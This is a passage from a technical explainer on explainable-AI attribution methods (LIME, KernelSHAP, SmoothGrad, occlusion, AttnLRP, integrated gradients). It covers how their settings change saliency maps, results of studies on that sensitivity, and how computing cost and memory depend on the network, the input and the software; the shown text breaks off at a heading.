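Patch size affects both the map and the number of forward passes. On these 512-pixel images, patches of 128, 32 and 8 pixels placed side by side take 16, 256 and 4,096 passes. Large patches produced higher scores because they hide more of the image, but they mixed land and water and couldn't show narrow rivers.

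SmoothGrad's noise level determines how wide an area it averages the gradient over. In the earlier example of a function with a bend at 1 and an input of 1.1, a noise level of 0.2 gave a target of 0.309. A level of 0.1 gives 0.159, and 0.3 gives 0.369. Increasing the number of noisy copies brings the estimate closer to the target for the chosen noise level.

Kernel width determines how local a LIME explanation is. For tables, the default is $0.75\sqrt{d}$ with $d$ columns. If the software has binned the columns, the distance between a sample and the original is the square root of the number of columns that differ. Even a sample that differs in every column then gets 41% of the original's weight, so the default explanation isn't very local. Halving the width reduces this to 3%. The image version uses a width of 0.25 and a different distance measure, while the Xplique library uses 45. Xplique's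 developer, DEEL-AI, warns that all the weights could be close to zero if users don't adjust the width to the size of the input.

For KernelSHAP, the choice of background data can reorder the top features, as the earlier results for loan applicants showed. SHAP's documentation suggests using the whole training set for small problems, and a single reference value or a k-means summary for larger ones. The R package kernelshap uses 200 background rows by default. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) used 100, partly because the Python library warns about slow run times above that number.

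### Defaults that change the explanation

LIME sorts numerical columns into quartiles by default, so its score for age measures the effect of being in the same age quartile as the person whose prediction is being explained, not the effect of each extra year. A wrapper library can reverse this default without the user noticing. For example, KDD Lab's *Source code for xailib.explainers.lime_explainer* calls the same LIME software but turns this binning off unless the user asks for it.

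By default, LIME also returns at most ten features for a table, so it would leave out two of Patel's 12 census columns. The number of features requested also changes how the software selects them. If it is six or fewer, the software adds features to the regression one at a time; otherwise, it fits all of them and keeps those with the largest weights.

KernelSHAP has a similar limit that is easier to miss. Since version 0.47.0 of the SHAP library, it has by default selected ten features and given the others a score of exactly 0. The scores must still add up to the same total, so the selected features' scores change to make up the difference. For example, if a model adds up the contributions of 12 features and the two smallest are 0.01 each, each of the other ten scores would be 0.002 too high when every coalition is evaluated.

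Feature selection is a defining setting because evaluating more coalitions doesn't undo it. With more than ten relevant features, default KernelSHAP therefore doesn't converge to the Shapley values. The previous default selected features only when the software had evaluated less than 20% of the possible coalitions. With the default number of samples, $2d + 2{,}048$, selection began at 14 features. Upgrading the library can thus change the map for a table with 11 to 13 columns even if the user's code stays the same. According to Seldon's *KernelSHAP* page, which covers another library with the same option, `0` or `False` turns selection off.

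### The SAM study

Bansal and colleagues ran what they describe as the first systematic study of sensitivity to settings. They used 1,735 ImageNet photographs that four classifiers all labelled correctly. The classifiers were the standard GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, plus robust versions trained to resist small adversarial changes to the image.

For each photograph, they changed one setting at a time and compared the maps using structural similarity, where 1 means identical. They also scored the maps on insertion, deletion and how well the highlighted region located the object. The table shows the results for the standard ResNet-50, with the standard deviation for a typical photograph in brackets:

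| Setting varied | Values | Similarity of maps | Localization error | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, noisy copies | 50 to 800 | 0.79 | 0.26 (0.11) | 0.20 (0.04) |
| Occlusion, patch size | 52 to 54 pixels | 0.96 | 0.46 (0.12) | 0.60 (0.02) |
| Occlusion, patch size | 5 to 53 pixels | 0.82 | 0.42 (0.28) | 0.48 (0.15) |
| LIME, seed | 5 seeds | 0.56 | 0.30 (0.16) | 0.72 (0.04) |
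| Meaningful Perturbation, seed | 5 seeds | 0.72 | 0.27 (0.19) | 0.62 (0.06) |

Changing the patch by one pixel hardly altered the maps but changed the localization error by 12 percentage points on ResNet-50 and 9 on GoogLeNet. These changes are about a quarter of the average errors, which were 46% and 35%, although the paper describes them as about 10% of the mean. If the test counted each photograph as a hit or a miss, as localization tests usually do, the figures mean that roughly a fifth of the photographs switched from one to the other, which a slight shift at the edge of the highlighted region can cause.

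Larger changes in patch size can make an object disappear from the map. Bansal and colleagues placed a tennis ball 84 pixels wide on a black background. Patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels gave blank maps because they never hid enough of the ball to lower the classifier's score. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, larger patches highlighted an area bigger than the ball. A user who doesn't know the size of the important object can't choose the right patch size in advance.

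A second analysis averaged the accuracy scores over all the photographs before measuring how much they varied. Changing the number of superpixels in LIME moved the average insertion score 130.5 times as much as changing the seed. In Meaningful Perturbation, changing the number of search steps had 74 times the effect of changing the seed, and changing the blur radius had 16.6 times the effect.

These ratios are so large because averaging over photographs cancels most of the seed's effect. A new seed raises the score of some photographs and lowers that of others. For a single photograph, the standard deviation across LIME seeds was about 0.043. If the changes are independent, the average over 1,735 photographs has a standard deviation of only $0.043/\sqrt{1735} \approx 0.001$. Changing the number of superpixels tends to shift many photographs' scores in the same direction, so averaging does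 not cancel its effect. Multiplying 0.001 by 130.5 gives about 0.13, roughly three times the seed's effect on one photograph.

Researchers can mostly ignore LIME's seed when they compare methods on a large dataset, but not when they explain a single image, because individual maps can vary with the seed even when the dataset average is stable.

Sensitivity also depended on the model. Accuracy scores varied 2.4 times less on average for the robust classifiers, and changing the number of noisy copies hardly affected their SmoothGrad maps. Occlusion and LIME were not consistently less sensitive on these classifiers. The robust ResNet-50 was also less accurate as a classifier, at 56% compared with 76% for the standard ResNet-50.

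### What later studies support

Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, took masking methods apart and recombined their components. They tried over 300 combinations on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three classifiers. Their score is the area under an insertion-style curve minus the area under a deletion-style curve, so higher is better. PDA (prediction difference analysis) scores a segment by how far the output falls on average when the segment is hidden. In the table, each column uses one method's formula on masks chosen in the same way:

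| Masks | PDA | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, random | 16.0 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 16.0 |
| 400, random | 22.9 | 24.1 | 22.3 | 22.9 |
| 4,000 or 8,000, random | 25.6 | 25.8 | 24.0 | 25.6 |
| 400, smallest and largest combinations first | 9.0 | 15.6 | 17.3 | 15.0 |

With 400 random masks, the choice of formula changed the score by at most 1.8 points, while changing how the masks were chosen lowered it by 5 to 14 points. This supports the SAM study's finding that details other than the method's name can matter most. Pihlgren and Främling aimed for 49 segments throughout, so their results don't show the effect of changing the number of superpixels.

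The formula did matter with 50 masks. The regressions in LIME and SHAP then had about as many unknowns as data points, and they scored less than half as high as simple averages.

Accuracy scores also have settings. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that insertion and deletion can rank methods differently depending on what replaces the removed pixels. When Schlegel and Hänsch removed regions by adding random noise, the network predicted water everywhere, so they had to design a different deletion test. The ratio of 130.5 in the SAM study comes from an insertion test that starts with an all-zero image, and another starting image might give a different ratio.

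### The cost of tuning

Trying $r$ values for each of $k$ settings in every combination takes $r^k$ runs. If each run explains $n$ inputs with $N$ passes per map, the total is

$$r^k \times n \times N$$

Testing three values for each of four LIME settings means testing 81 combinations. On 100 images with 1,000 samples per map, this takes 8.1 million forward passes, or about 22 hours at 10 milliseconds each. Plain gradients for the same 100 images take about as much computation as 200 forward passes. Pihlgren and Främling needed close to a billion model calls, even though some of their combinations shared calls.

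In LIME, kernel width, the penalty and feature selection affect only the regression, so a program can save the model's outputs and refit the regression for each value. If two of four settings affect only the regression, a grid search with three values per setting needs model outputs for 9 combinations instead of 81. Saved outputs can also be reused when changing feature selection in KernelSHAP. Changing the superpixels, the baseline or SmoothGrad's noise level requires running the model again.

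Precision settings don't belong in the grid, since users can choose them separately by increasing them until the map stops changing. Varying one setting at a time also reduces the number of runs. With $k$ settings and $r$ values each, it takes $1 + k(r-1)$ runs, or 9 for four settings with three values each, but it misses interactions like the one between segmentation and distance.

Some methods need little or no search over settings. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution* describes a method whose only setting is a number of clusters, from two to the number of classes, so a dataset with seven classes takes six runs. LINEX, one of the methods in its comparison, had six settings on a dataset of clothing images, and trying three values for each would give 729 combinations. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (2025) uses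 a version of LRP with three extra parameters, but provides rules for setting them from the model's parameters.

Tuning also needs a score to optimise, usually one for accuracy. If missing pixels are replaced with black when computing that score, the search will favour explanations that suit a black fill. The settings that do well on one test may therefore include a baseline that doesn't make sense for the question.

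### Whether fewer settings are better

Boggust and colleagues argue that methods with few influential settings suit users who lack the time or expertise to tune them, and data that differ from those used for tuning. The radiologist they interviewed worried that a software vendor might choose the wrong value and put patients at risk. Fewer settings also leave less room to pick values that give a convenient map. But Boggust and colleagues say a method with influential settings may be preferable if researchers have tuned it carefully and it has other advantages, such as SmoothGrad's cleaner maps.

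Sarpong and Commey argue that every post-hoc saliency method depends on assumptions, for example about what an absent feature means, and that researchers should report them alongside the map. A method without a baseline setting may still have a fixed baseline. Input × Gradient uses zero, and one version of TreeSHAP uses the stored fractions of training samples that went down each branch. Similarly, plain gradients are SmoothGrad with the noise level fixed at 0.

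The second argument is correct about what the scores mean, but a fixed choice still has a practical advantage. Two people who run plain gradients on the same model and output get the same scores, while with LIME they may have made half a dozen different choices. A fixed choice becomes a problem when it is wrong for the data. A radiologist can replace the black baseline in integrated gradients, but replacing it in Input × Gradient requires changing the preprocessing and hence the model. For X-rays, a visible baseline setting with a justified value is therefore safer than a hidden one.

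### Measuring sensitivity over a stated range

A claim that a method is sensitive to patch size should state the range of sizes tested, because the measured sensitivity depends on that range. On ResNet-50, the standard deviation of the localization error was 0.12 for patches of 52 to 54 pixels and 0.28 for patches of 5 to 53 pixels. The range should contain only values that a careful user might choose, and the user should set it before looking at any maps. For patch size, it could run from the size of the smallest object of interest to that of the largest.

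Let $a_1, \dots, a_r$ be the chosen values, $\phi_a(x)$ the map of input $x$ with value $a$, and $D$ a measure of the difference between two maps. The sensitivity for one input is the largest difference between any two of the maps:

$$S(x) = \max_{j,k}\, D\bigl(\phi_{a_j}(x),\, \phi_{a_k}(x)\bigr)$$

A practical procedure is:

1. Choose at least 50 inputs, and set the precision settings high enough that they no longer affect the map noticeably.
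2. Compute the maps for all $r$ values with the same seed, and calculate $S(x)$ for each input.
3. For a random method, return to the default value, use $r$ different seeds and calculate the same maximum. This gives a noise floor for comparison.
4. Report the median and the 90th percentile of $S(x)$ across inputs, next to the same figures for the seeds.
5. Repeat for each defining setting, then test a few combinations of extreme values to look for interactions.

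The number of seeds should match the number of values tested, because the largest difference among five maps is usually greater than the difference between two. With five values and five seeds, each input needs nine maps, since the default run belongs to both sets. For 50 inputs, LIME with 1,000 samples therefore needs 450,000 forward passes per setting.

The measure $D$ has to suit the setting being varied. A 128-pixel patch hides 256 times the area of an 8-pixel patch and usually gives higher scores, so comparing raw scores would exaggerate the difference between the maps. Enlarging both maps to the same size and comparing their pixel rankings avoids this. For a baseline or fill value, counting how often a score changes sign is also useful, because a rank correlation of absolute values would miss the sign reversals that Schlegel and Hänsch found.

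## How the network, the input and the software change the cost

Rawal and colleagues used SHAP to explain a language model's predictions of court appeal outcomes. Each map took an average of 1,320 seconds on a computer without a GPU, compared with 2.5 seconds for Patel's KernelSHAP maps of census records. The court maps took longer even though each used 500 samples and each census map used 60,000 model evaluations. One evaluation of the language model took about 2.6 seconds, roughly 60,000 times as long as one evaluation of Patel's random forest.

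Estimating running time therefore requires the time per pass as well as the number of passes. The time per pass depends mostly on the network, and some methods don't work on some networks at all. The input matters most for methods that need a separate pass for each feature. Software affects how many passes can run in parallel and how much memory they use.

### Which methods run on which network

*Does Explainability Transfer?*, a benchmark from August 2026, tested 13 methods on eight image classifiers. One is a convolutional network, and the other seven are transformers or hybrids that use attention layers, which pass information between different parts of the image.

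| Network | How it combines information across the image | Methods that ran |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutions | 11 |
| ViT-B/16 | Attention between all patches | 13 |
| Swin-B | Attention within shifting windows | 11 |
| PVT-v2-B2 | Attention to a reduced set of positions | 11 |
| MaxViT-S | Attention within blocks and across a sparse grid | 11 |
| MobileViT-v2 | Convolutions and attention | 11 |
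| EfficientViT-B1 and B2 | A cheaper form of attention called linear attention | 11 |

The researchers used the same 1,000 photographs for every network, explained each network's top class, and scaled all the maps to the same range before scoring them. The networks have 9 to 88 million parameters, so differences in the results may reflect size as well as design.

Six gradient methods ran everywhere, as did Grad-CAM, its variant Grad-CAM++, occlusion, RISE and LIME. Attention Rollout and AttnLRP ran only on ViT-B/16. This network cuts the image into 196 patches, called tokens, and adds a class token that gathers information for the final decision. Each attention layer $\ell$ has a matrix $A_\ell$ of weights that show how much each token draws on every other. Rollout combines these matrices from the first layer to the last:

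$$R_\ell = \tfrac12\,(A_\ell + I)\,R_{\ell-1}$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents the connections that bypass the attention layer, and the map is the class token's row of the final matrix. Computing the map takes one forward pass and no backward pass. But the other six transformers have no class token, so their final matrix has no such row.

AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers, has published rules only for standard attention, so the researchers left the results for the other networks blank instead of reporting results from generic rules. Captum's own LRP didn't run on any of the transformers, because each contained a layer type that Captum doesn't support.

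A method can also run without error but give a poor map. On ResNet-50, the highest-scoring pixel of the Grad-CAM map fell inside a box around the object for 98% of photographs. On EfficientViT-B2, it did so for only 55%, compared with 61% for a random pixel, 92% for SmoothGrad and 90% for LIME. A user who chose Grad-CAM for its short backward pass would therefore need a method with more passes on EfficientViT-B2, though not necessarily a masking method. Grad-CAM++, which weights each position using higher-order derivatives, failed to produce a usable map for 78 of 100 images on MaxViT-S.

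The ranking of methods on one network only weakly predicted the ranking on another (average rank correlation 0.35). The benchmark's timing table averages over the networks, so it doesn't show how much each network slows a method down.

### How AttnLRP goes back through attention

An attention layer computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares every query with every key to get a matrix of scores $Z$. The softmax function then turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is a weighted average of the values:

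$$Z = \frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}, \qquad A = \mathrm{softmax}(Z), \qquad O = AV$$

Here $d$ is the length of each query. Ordinary LRP rules assume that a layer multiplies its input by fixed weights, but $A$ and $V$ both depend on the input. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derived rules for this case. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) sets out their order within an attention layer:

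1. Split the relevance of the output $O$ equally between the weights $A$ and the values $V$.
2. Pass the weights' share back through the softmax to the scores $Z$.
3. Split the scores' relevance equally between the queries and the keys.

For step 2, let $r_i$ be the relevance of weight $a_i$ in one row, and $z_i$ the score it came from. The relevance of the score is

$$R(z_i) = z_i\Bigl(r_i - a_i\sum_j r_j\Bigr)$$

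Outside the attention product, AttnLRP passes relevance unchanged through activation functions and through the division by the input's magnitude in normalisation layers.

Suppose a token gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2 to two tokens with values of 5 and 10. The output is 4 + 2 = 6, and let its relevance also be 6. Step 1 assigns a relevance of 2 each to the first weight and value, and 1 each to the second weight and value. Scores of 1.386 and 0 produce these weights, so the first score gets a relevance of $1.386 \times (2 - 0.8 \times 3) = -0.55$ and the second gets 0. The first score's relevance is negative because more attention to the token with a value of 5 would bring the weighted average below 6.

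The weights have a total relevance of 3, but only −0.55 reaches the scores. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes this loss and justifies it on the grounds that a softmax gives non-zero weights even when every score is zero, so it behaves like a layer with a bias, which can absorb relevance.

The ordinary gradient of the output with respect to the first score is $0.8 \times (5 - 6) = -0.8$. Multiplying it by the score gives −1.11, exactly twice AttnLRP's result. In general, AttnLRP's rules for attention are equivalent to an ordinary backward pass that multiplies the gradient reaching the values by 1/2 and those reaching the queries and keys by 1/4. With similar small changes at the other layers, a program can compute AttnLRP as Input × Gradient with an altered gradient. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses this form,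 with a single backward pass. AttnLRP's software library, LXT, also has an explicit version that applies each rule separately, which its documentation describes as slow.

Conservative propagation (CP-LRP) is a simpler alternative that treats the attention weights as constants. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes it as passing relevance through the values only. In the example, the two values would receive relevance of 4 and 2, and the queries and keys would receive none.

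Achtibat and colleagues tested how far the output fell when they removed the most relevant features first, compared with the least relevant first. A larger gap is better:

| Method | ViT-B/16, photographs | LLaMa 2-7b, film reviews | LLaMa 2-7b, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
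| AtMan, which masks tokens inside attention | 0.70 | −0.20 | 3.31 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | Not run | Not run |
| CP-LRP | 6.06 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

KernelSHAP required too much computation for the larger language models. Propagating relevance back through the softmax barely improved on CP-LRP for photographs but helped much more for text. Achtibat and colleagues recommend skipping that step for vision transformers when speed matters. Vision transformers need a carefully chosen value of $\gamma$, while the language models used the $\epsilon$ rule throughout.

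The AttnLRP paper reports that, with a memory-saving technique called checkpointing, the method takes two forward passes and one backward pass for any number of tokens. Masking one token at a time takes about one forward pass per token, so the longest prompt in the paper's question-answering test, at 4,060 tokens, would need about 4,060 forward passes, compared with the equivalent of three for AttnLRP. However, AttnLRP needs more memory, and the amount grows with the number of layers. The paper's text describes this growth as logarithmic, but its table gives the square root of the number of layers, which matches checkpointing with one extra forward pass.

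### The number of features

A backward pass gives the gradient for every feature at once, so a gradient map takes the same number of passes for 12 features as for 50,000. Feature ablation replaces one feature at a time with a baseline value, which takes one pass per feature plus one for the original input. Occlusion with patches placed side by side follows the same rule, with patches as the features. With $d$ features, permutation sampling with ten pairs of orders takes $20d - 18$ passes:

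| Input | Features | Feature ablation | Permutation sampling | Plain gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census record | 12 columns | 13 | 222 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Photograph | 50 superpixels | 51 | 982 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| The same photograph | 50,176 pixels | 50,177 | 1,003,502 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Long prompt | 100 sentences | 101 | 1,982 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| The same prompt | 2,000 tokens | 2,001 | 39,982 | 1 forward, 1 backward |

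These counts assume a single baseline. LIME, RISE and KernelSHAP fall between the two extremes. The user sets the number of samples, but inputs with more features require more samples for the same precision.

Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Time to Focus*, showed what this means for time series. They ran 12 methods on a version of the classifier AlexNet adapted to six datasets, with one feature for each combination of channel and time step:

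| Dataset | Time steps | Channels | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECG5000 | 140 | 1 | 140 |
| Anomaly | 50 | 3 | 150 |
| FordA | 500 | 1 | 500 |
| CharacterTrajectories | 182 | 3 | 546 |
| UWaveGestureLibraryAll | 945 | 1 | 945 |
| FaceDetection | 62 | 144 | 8,928 |

The methods took 41 times as long on FaceDetection as on Anomaly, and four times as long as on the other five datasets combined. FaceDetection has 60 times as many features as Anomaly and 3.9 times as many as the other five combined, so computing time grew roughly in line with the number of features. Feature ablation, feature permutation and occlusion slowed down most. Mercier and colleagues considered KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling almost impossible to use in real time at their default settings. They limited their tests of accuracy and robustness to 100 inputs per dataset because of the computing time.

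The extra passes didn't always give better maps. One test restored data points in order of importance until the classifier's output matched its original prediction on 90% of inputs. On FaceDetection, feature ablation needed 25% of the points and Input × Gradient needed 26%. Feature ablation was better on ECG5000, at 6% against 18%, but worse on UWaveGestureLibraryAll, at 26% against 12%.

Treating each channel of FaceDetection as one feature would cut feature ablation from 8,929 passes to 145, but the map would no longer show which time steps were important. Grouping pixels into superpixels or words into sentences also reduces the number of passes and makes the map less detailed. Grouping can also reveal redundant evidence that hiding one word at a time misses, such as two words that each support the same prediction.

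Grouping inputs exponentially reduces the computation needed for Shapley values. *Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) explained how a financial language model scored the sentiment of "The company reported strong earnings for this quarter". Scoring all eight words separately would involve 256 coalitions. Chen and Guo left out the first three words and treated "strong", "earnings" and "for this quarter" as three features, which reduced the number to eight coalitions. The features scored 0.95, 0.05 and −0.02 respectively, which add up to the difference between the model's sentiment for this sentence and for a neutral one.

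Grouping tokens doesn't reduce the number of passes for a gradient method. A program can compute Input × Gradient or integrated gradients for every token and add up the scores within each sentence afterwards. With masking, the user has to choose the groups before running the model.

### Prompts, answers and outputs

Longer prompts slow down token-by-token feature ablation because it needs more passes and each pass takes more time. Most of a language model's layers take time in proportion to the number of tokens, so going from 1,000 tokens to 2,000 roughly doubles the time for a gradient map but quadruples it for feature ablation. Attention compares every pair of tokens, so very long prompts slow both methods down even more.

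The user must also choose which output to explain. Sarpong and Commey list the score of a single token, the probability of the whole answer, and measures such as whether the answer is correct. Suppose a model gives a 200-token answer to a 1,000-token prompt. If the explainer keeps that answer fixed, one forward pass over the prompt and answer gives the probability of every answer token. The 1,001 passes of feature ablation are then enough for 200 maps, one for each answer token.

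A gradient method needs a backward pass for each answer token's map, so 200 maps take one forward and 200 backward passes. Feature ablation needs about 500 times as many passes as plain gradients for one answer token, but only about five times as many for all 200. A single gradient map for the whole answer needs only one backward pass, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. Achtibat and colleagues note that software can combine the maps for several answer tokens in this way. This doesn't work if the software adds the maps' absolute values instead.

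*Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025) shows how much computing time can depend on the output being explained. The study used Input × Gradient to explain both a language model's next-word predictions and how well its internal values predict readers' brain activity. With the same two-billion-parameter model and text on one H100 GPU, the first task took 35 minutes and the second nearly 40 hours. A likely reason is that brain recordings cover many locations, which gives the second task more outputs to explain.

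If an explainer needs a new answer for every masked prompt, as in the disease-diagnosis experiment with GPT-4.1-mini, the amount of computation also depends on answer length, because the model generates each answer one token at a time. Ten symptoms give 1,024 coalitions, so 200-token answers take 204,800 generation steps.

*AttriBoT* (2024) combines three ways to speed up leave-one-out, which removes one passage of the prompt at a time and measures the change in the probability of the original answer:

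- It reuses stored keys and values for the text before the removed passage, which stay the same because each token draws only on earlier ones. With passages of equal length, this saves about half the work on the prompt.
- It scores large sections first and then looks only inside the important ones. For ten paragraphs of ten sentences, scoring the paragraphs and then the sentences in the best two takes 30 passes instead of 100.
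- It runs a smaller model whose scores resemble those of the model of interest.

Together these made leave-one-out more than 300 times as fast in some settings, and 30 times as efficient as generating the answer. The smaller model introduces an error that more passes can't remove, because the scores describe the smaller model and not the full one. A user can check a few scores against the full model.

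### Measured times on language models

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) timed several methods on film reviews. The last column divides each time on Llama by the time needed to read off the attention weights, which takes about one forward pass:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, seconds | Mistral-7B, seconds | Approximate forward passes on Llama |
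|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.31 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Plain gradients | 0.63 | 0.81 | 2 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.63 | 0.80 | 2 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.95 | 1.35 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 6.45 | 9.05 | 21 |
| ReAGent | 17.50 | 18.70 | 56 |
| Value Zeroing | 45.20 | 47.80 | 146 |

On Llama, the measured costs of the first four methods almost exactly match those calculated from their algorithms. A gradient map took as long as two forward passes, and DeepLIFT as long as three. Integrated gradients took about as long as ten gradient maps, so it either used far fewer steps than Captum's default of 50 or ran several steps at once. ReAGent and Value Zeroing are slow because they replace tokens and rerun the model many times.

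Value Zeroing, the slowest method, was less accurate than integrated gradients on one of the paper's tests with the same reviews, scoring 0.721 against 0.745 (higher is better). Input × Gradient scored 0.698, slightly below the 0.707 for random scores, so its speed was of little use on this test.

The number of passes integrated gradients needs doesn't depend on the size of the model. Fifty steps take about as much computation as 100 forward passes through the same model. But each pass through a large model needs many more calculations than a pass through a small one, and may need several GPUs. Sarpong and Commey warn that integrated gradients takes too much computation to be practical for a model with a trillion parameters.

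### Batching

A GPU can process many inputs together as a batch. Masked copies of an input don't depend on one another, so they suit this well. If starting a batch takes $a$ milliseconds and each input adds $b$, then $N$ passes in batches of size $B$ take

$$T = \lceil N/B \rceil\,a + N\,b$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. Take feature ablation on a photograph with 196 patches, which needs 197 passes. Suppose that $a$ is 9 milliseconds, $b$ is 1 millisecond, and each image in a batch needs 8 megabytes:

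| Batch size | Batches | Forward passes | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 197 | 197 | 1.97 seconds | 8 MB |
| 8 | 25 | 197 | 0.42 seconds | 64 MB |
| 32 | 7 | 197 | 0.26 seconds | 256 MB |
| 197 | 1 | 197 | 0.21 seconds | 1,576 MB |

Using batches of 32 makes computing the map nearly eight times as fast, although the network still processes 197 images. Raising the batch size from 32 to 197 takes six times the memory and saves only another 0.05 seconds, because at 32 nearly all the time already goes to the calculations. A single long prompt can keep a GPU busy, so batching usually helps less with large language models than with small image classifiers.

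Gradient methods can batch their steps too. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) reports 0.454 seconds per short text for integrated gradients with 300 steps and 0.046 seconds for DeepLIFT. Integrated gradients needed about 200 times as much computation but took only ten times as long, most likely because the software ran many steps together. SequentialIG, a variant that follows a separate path for each word, took 4.7 seconds.

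Some papers count a whole batch as one pass. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which uses LRP to trace connections inside language models, reports that batching reduces $n$ backward passes to $\lceil n/B \rceil$, where $B$ is the batch size. For 1,000 targets in batches of 50, that is 20 passes. The GPU still does the calculations for all 1,000 targets, so this count measures how often the program calls the network rather than how much computation it uses.

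Batching also delays the first result. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) timed each masking method with the largest batch its implementation and memory allowed, and notes that the times reflect throughput, not the wait for a single image. Batching can't combine steps that depend on one another. Meaningful Perturbation's 300 steps have to run in order, although a program can search for several images' masks at once.

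### Making a map fit in memory

Gradient methods run out of memory sooner than masking methods. In the earlier example of a 50-layer network, a 16-gigabyte card could hold 80 images at once for gradients. Integrated gradients would then need one batch for 50 steps but four for 300.

The user can first save memory by switching off gradients for the model's weights. A model with eight billion parameters at two bytes each takes 16 gigabytes, and its weight gradients would take another 16. With language models, the user still has to request gradients for the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens, because a token's identity number has no usable gradient. With masking methods, the user can switch off gradient tracking completely.

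Checkpointing keeps the values from only some layers and recomputes the others during the backward pass. For a network of 100 layers, the software might keep every tenth layer's values and recompute ten layers at a time. It then holds about 20 layers' values instead of 100. In general, a network of $L$ layers needs memory for about $2\sqrt L$ layers' values, which explains the square root in AttnLRP's published memory requirement. Recomputing takes roughly one more forward pass, so a gradient map takes about as much computation as three forward passes rather than two. The map stays the same apart from possible rounding differences.

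With long prompts, the attention matrices can take up most of the memory. For 8,000 tokens, 32 attention heads and two bytes per number, they take 4.1 gigabytes in one layer and would take 131 gigabytes in 32 such layers. Kernels such as FlashAttention avoid storing the full matrices by computing attention in small blocks, adding each block's result to a running total and discarding the block. They recompute the blocks during the backward pass.

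Plain gradients, Input × Gradient and integrated gradients can all use these kernels. Attention Rollout can't, because it needs the full attention matrices, so the user has to switch to a slower implementation that stores them. The explicit version of AttnLRP also works on these matrices, but the version that scales the gradients of the queries, keys and values doesn't need them, so it can use the faster kernels.

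Lower precision also saves memory. Achtibat and colleagues ran their models in a 16-bit format and stored the linear weights of Mixtral 8x7b, a large language model, in four bits each. They didn't test how this affected the maps, and they list the effect as an open question.

### Models behind a paid interface

Many companies offer their models only through an API and charge for each call. Users of these models can't compute gradients, choose the attention kernel or store keys and values between layers. They can shorten the wait by sending several requests at once, but they still pay for every call.

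With a 1,000-token prompt, one map uses up to half a million input tokens at SHAP's default of 500 calls and five million at LIME's default of 5,000. At one dollar per million tokens, explaining 1,000 predictions would cost up to $500 with SHAP or $5,000 with LIME, compared with one dollar for the predictions themselves. Treating sentences as features reduces the number of samples needed, but the user has to set it below the default to benefit.

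Some interfaces return only a label, such as "yes" or "no". Hiding one sentence often leaves the label unchanged, even if it lowers the label's probability. If the model's answers vary at random, a user can estimate the probability by repeating each call, but ten repeats mean the map takes ten times as many calls. Rawal and colleagues use this problem to argue for their method, Rule of Thumb, which makes no extra calls.

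## How to time the methods fairly and report the results

Published run times can differ on which of two methods is faster. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (Klotz, Burgert and Demir, 2025) reports 28.63 seconds for LIME and 2.04 seconds for occlusion when explaining classifiers of satellite images. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, the benchmark of eight image classifiers, LIME was faster, taking 1.49 seconds while occlusion took 11.01.

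| | Klotz and colleagues | *Does Explainability Transfer?* |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 28.63 s | 1.49 s |
| Occlusion | 2.04 s | 11.01 s |
| Grad-CAM | 0.12 s | 0.03 s |
| Image size | 120 pixels | 224 pixels |
| Network | ResNet-18 | Average over eight networks |
| GPU | H100 | One NVIDIA GPU, model not stated |
| Occlusion patch | 50 pixels, moving 10 at a time | Not stated |
| LIME superpixels | 15 | Not stated |
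| LIME samples | Not stated | Not stated |

### Settings that can reverse the order

On a 120-pixel image, a 50-pixel patch that moves 10 pixels at a time has eight positions along each side. Occlusion therefore takes 65 forward passes, counting the one for the unmasked image. A larger image or a smaller step adds many more. The table keeps the 50-pixel patch, gives LIME 1,000 samples and assumes that every pass takes the same time:

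| Image size | Step between positions | Occlusion passes | LIME passes | Faster method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 pixels | 10 pixels | 65 | 1,000 | Occlusion, by a factor of 15 |
| 224 pixels | 10 pixels | 325 | 1,000 | Occlusion, by a factor of 3 |
| 224 pixels | 3 pixels | 3,482 | 1,000 | LIME, by a factor of 3.5 |

Differences like these could explain both results. If every pass took the same time in the satellite study, LIME used about 910 samples. The benchmark's ratio would result from about 7,400 occlusion positions and 1,000 LIME samples, or from 370 positions and 50 samples.

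Batching could also change which methods are fastest. In the earlier example of feature ablation, each batch took 9 milliseconds to start and each image added 1 millisecond, so 64 masked images take 640 milliseconds one at a time but 73 in a single batch. If a program batches the passes of one method and not the other, the ratio between their times can change almost ninefold. LIME also has its own overhead, which took up most of its time in some of the Atari tests.

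Other differences affect the times but not the order. Klotz and colleagues ran each method separately for each of the six labels in their timing dataset. If LIME's 28.63 seconds covers all six maps, one map took less than five seconds, and the time for occlusion should also be divided by six.

### Gradient times that don't match the number of passes

The benchmark's timing table also has a problem within the gradient methods. The table below compares each time with the time for plain gradients:

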